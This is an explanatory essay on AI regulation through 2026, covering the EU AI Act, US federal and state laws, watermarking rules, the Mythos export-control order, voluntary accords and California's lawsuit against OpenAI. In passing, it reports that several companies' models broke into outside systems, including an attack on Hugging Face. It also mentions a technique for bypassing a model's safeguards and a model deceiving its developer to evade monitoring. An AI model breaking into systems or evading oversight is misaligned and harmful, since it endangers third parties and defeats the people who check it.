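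The accuracy of an audit also depends on who picks the auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to randomly chosen plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

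An audit law can also fail because companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool has too little influence on hiring to be covered.

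### Europe's dispute over general-purpose models

The main argument in 2022 was about the fourth measure. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, so its provider would have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Providers of most other software would have few duties or none. The draft had no rule for models such as GPT-3, which have no single intended purpose.

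This meant that a small firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would be responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI, which had the data, would not be responsible because it wasn't selling a hiring tool. The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their answer to this problem three times in little over a year.

| Date | Text | Duties of the general-purpose model's maker |
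|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | No specific rule |
| November 2021 | Slovenian compromise | None, unless it sells the model for a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French compromise | Some of the high-risk duties, if customers could use the model in a high-risk system |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | High-risk duties, adapted later by the Commission |

Large American companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever decided how a model was used. OpenAI told European officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses, according to a document that *Time* published the next year. Microsoft and Google made similar arguments. A maker can't foresee every use of a model, and a duty to manage the risks of its "intended purpose" makes little sense if it has no such purpose.

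Advocates of open-source software worried about liability. In *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that people who give a model away could become legally responsible for what others build with it. He thought many would stop publishing their models, which would give large companies even more control over the field. He wanted the law to regulate those who put a model to a risky use.

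Civil society groups replied that exempting the makers would let the most powerful companies avoid responsibility. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued that this would push the costs onto small European firms that could not inspect or repair the models they bought. In April 2023 more than 50 experts and institutions backed an AI Now Institute paper that reached the same conclusion, and said a maker should not be able to escape its duties with a standard legal disclaimer.

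The Council's position of 6 December 2022 covered any general-purpose system that might be used in a high-risk one, including open-source systems. But the Commission would first have to consult the public, study the costs and decide how each duty should apply, all within 18 months of the law taking effect. The position exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted any maker that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the maker had reason to expect that customers would ignore them.

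OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public six days earlier. That strengthened the case for regulating the makers, because millions of people were now using a general-purpose model directly, with no other company in between to regulate. Each side was partly right. Only the maker can document the training data or fix a fault for every customer at once, but how much a hiring decision depends on the model's answer is known only to the employer.

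The European Parliament proposed separate duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A compromise in December 2023 gave all model makers some basic duties and the makers of the most powerful models several more.

### Washington in 2022

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. It set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or access to important services:

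- systems should be safe and effective
- they should not discriminate
- people should have control over their data
- people should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result
- people should be able to turn to a human instead

The document recommended testing before release, with not releasing a system at all as a possible outcome. But it was not binding. Like the first European draft, it dealt with particular uses such as hiring and credit, so it gave the developer of a general-purpose model little idea of what to test.

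Two weeks earlier, Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress, had written to the national security adviser and the White House science office about Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornography of real people and pictures of violently beaten Asian women. She urged them to use whatever powers they had, including export controls, against the release of unsafe models.

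Her letter described real abuse, but export controls were a poor remedy for it. Stability AI had published the weights a month before, so people around the world already had copies. American export rules also generally don't cover published information. A government can use such controls much more effectively against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as Anthropic found in 2026.

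### Why not leave it to the companies?

The economic argument for regulation is that a developer does not pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company $100 million, but would add a 2% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, so the early release would cost society more than the company gains. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $20 million and it will still want to release early. Lawsuits can partly correct this, but victims often can't prove which model harmed them, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

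Voluntary promises have been patchy. In July 2023 seven American companies made safety commitments to President Biden. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of these called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

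Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. Companies have reason not to disclose security details, so some were probably doing more than they disclosed.

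In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, which he could do without Congress because it was an executive order.

Opponents of early regulation fear that legislators will choose the wrong test, and there is good evidence for this. Lawmakers wanted a simple way to identify the most dangerous models, so they used the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, about 30 times what GPT-3 needed. California set its threshold at 10^26. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Faisal's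 account of the company's loss curve. California also counts later training. If Faisal's count does too, the state's main law on frontier models may not cover most of these models.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had raised a similar objection when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, saying that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters of thresholds reply that officials can revise them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can also apply the same rules to a model that falls below it, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European approach looks better suited to a field where methods improve this quickly.

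Rules can also favour companies that are already large. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm earning $10 million and 0.005% for one earning $20 billion. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small companies. These exemptions protect competition, but they rest on the assumption that a small company can't build a dangerous model, which becomes less true as computing gets cheaper.

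The hardest objection to regulation is that laws have limited reach abroad. A European or Californian law can bind a foreign company that sells there, but the company may avoid it by staying out of that market. Meta, for example, did not give people or companies based in the EU a licence to use the Llama 3.2 models that could process images. National laws also can't stop someone from downloading model weights published abroad. Regulation therefore works best on companies that want access to a large market. In 2026, these still included nearly all the companies with the strongest models.

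### Which rules bind in December 2026?

| Measure | Legally binding? | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes, with penalties since 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or restrictions on the model |
| EU labelling rules | Yes | Fine with the same limits |
| California's frontier-model law | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
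| New York's frontier-model law | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call | No | Bad publicity |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, and a single Californian penalty would be at most $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties on new general-purpose models began a year later. Makers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Makers must keep technical documentation, give their business customers the information they need, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Makers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them (including by red teaming),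 reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that follows it should send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

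For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

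It is unclear whether the office can use its powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. It is debatable whether the Act required OpenAI to report an accident during an internal test, since the Act's duties are tied to models that companies put on the European market.

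National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also delayed the rules for high-risk uses. Most moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Europe therefore regulates the makers of general-purpose models, which the Act's first draft left out, before most of the uses that draft was written to control.

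### Labels on generated content

Under the European rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, a chatbot must tell people that they are not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it clearly. Makers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output in a way that software can read. New systems had to comply at once, but those already on sale had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

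Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to meet these duties. OpenAI, one of the signatories, combines Google's SynthID watermark with signed records of where a file came from. It has said it will extend its marking to text, although it had earlier held back its watermark for ChatGPT.

China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. California passed a narrower law in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026. It covers images, video and sound but not text, and applies only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must add hidden marks and offer the public a free tool for detecting them.

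None of these laws stops users of open-weight models from switching the watermark off. For the worst material, Europe has gone beyond labels and, since 2 December 2026, has banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban gives the authorities a clear case against the operator of an "undressing" website, but does little about a person running an old copy of Stable Diffusion at home.

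### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Leading developers had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and the state now requires one from any company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company still decides what its framework contains, but the state can penalise it for not following that framework.

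Such developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. Unlike the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, this law doesn't require yearly outside audits.

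Its definition of an incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, might well fall outside the definition.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. That office may be the most useful part, because incident reports achieve little unless somebody with technical knowledge reads them.

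Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the order also asked for a proposal to Congress. The resulting National Policy Framework (White House, 2026) had not become law as of July.

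Companies reasonably complain that fifty different sets of state rules would be costly to follow. But California's and New York's rules are similar, and both exempt small firms. The federal government also proposed removing the state rules before it had passed any of its own.

### Switching off Mythos

In June 2026 the US federal government showed that it already had considerable power over the release of a model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government used export-control law to order the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

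Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration it had seen, the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. This account comes from the company that had the most at stake in the order, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

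On about 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations without explaining how it had chosen them, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). It then lifted the controls altogether, and *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that access would return from 1 July. Anthropic had added a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

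Those who want stronger regulation can point out that the order worked within hours and led to a better safeguard in under three weeks. No voluntary board could have done that. But the order also shows why the power to issue such orders needs rules. Anthropic had given American and British officials a chance to attack the safeguards before launch, and could not have known the standard it was later said to have failed. If the standard was that nobody can bypass a filter, no developer could meet it. A published test, a deadline for giving reasons and a right of appeal would have placed little burden on the government.

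A separate executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for the government to review the most advanced systems. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework behind it. They objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a confidential process gave the government early access to these systems on terms the public could not see.

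### Promises, and a lawsuit

After a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, the White House chose another voluntary agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks:

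1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor that checks them again
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws may eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

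The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives these details.

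This order is odd because the auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check against. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, which is the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The White House could fix this cheaply by having someone else assign the auditors and by publishing their findings. Even without those changes, the accord goes further than the promises of 2023 because it names the checks and sets dates by which outsiders can see whether companies have hired auditors.

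The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has broader membership and weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

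A week later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to use older law against OpenAI. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He argues that building such models without adequate safeguards is a "public nuisance" because it endangers the public. States have also used this legal idea against polluters and opioid makers. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million penalties in the state's frontier-model law.

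OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had found, and that it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta's disclosures of their own incidents that summer give the first point some support, but it is a weak defence, because a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to the one next door. It will be harder for the court to decide whether a nuisance claim fits an attack that mainly hurt one company and whose wider danger is what a future attack might do.

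Bonta also says that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. If a court agrees, breaking a voluntary promise will become riskier, at least in California. Companies may then keep their promises more carefully, or their lawyers may advise them to promise less.
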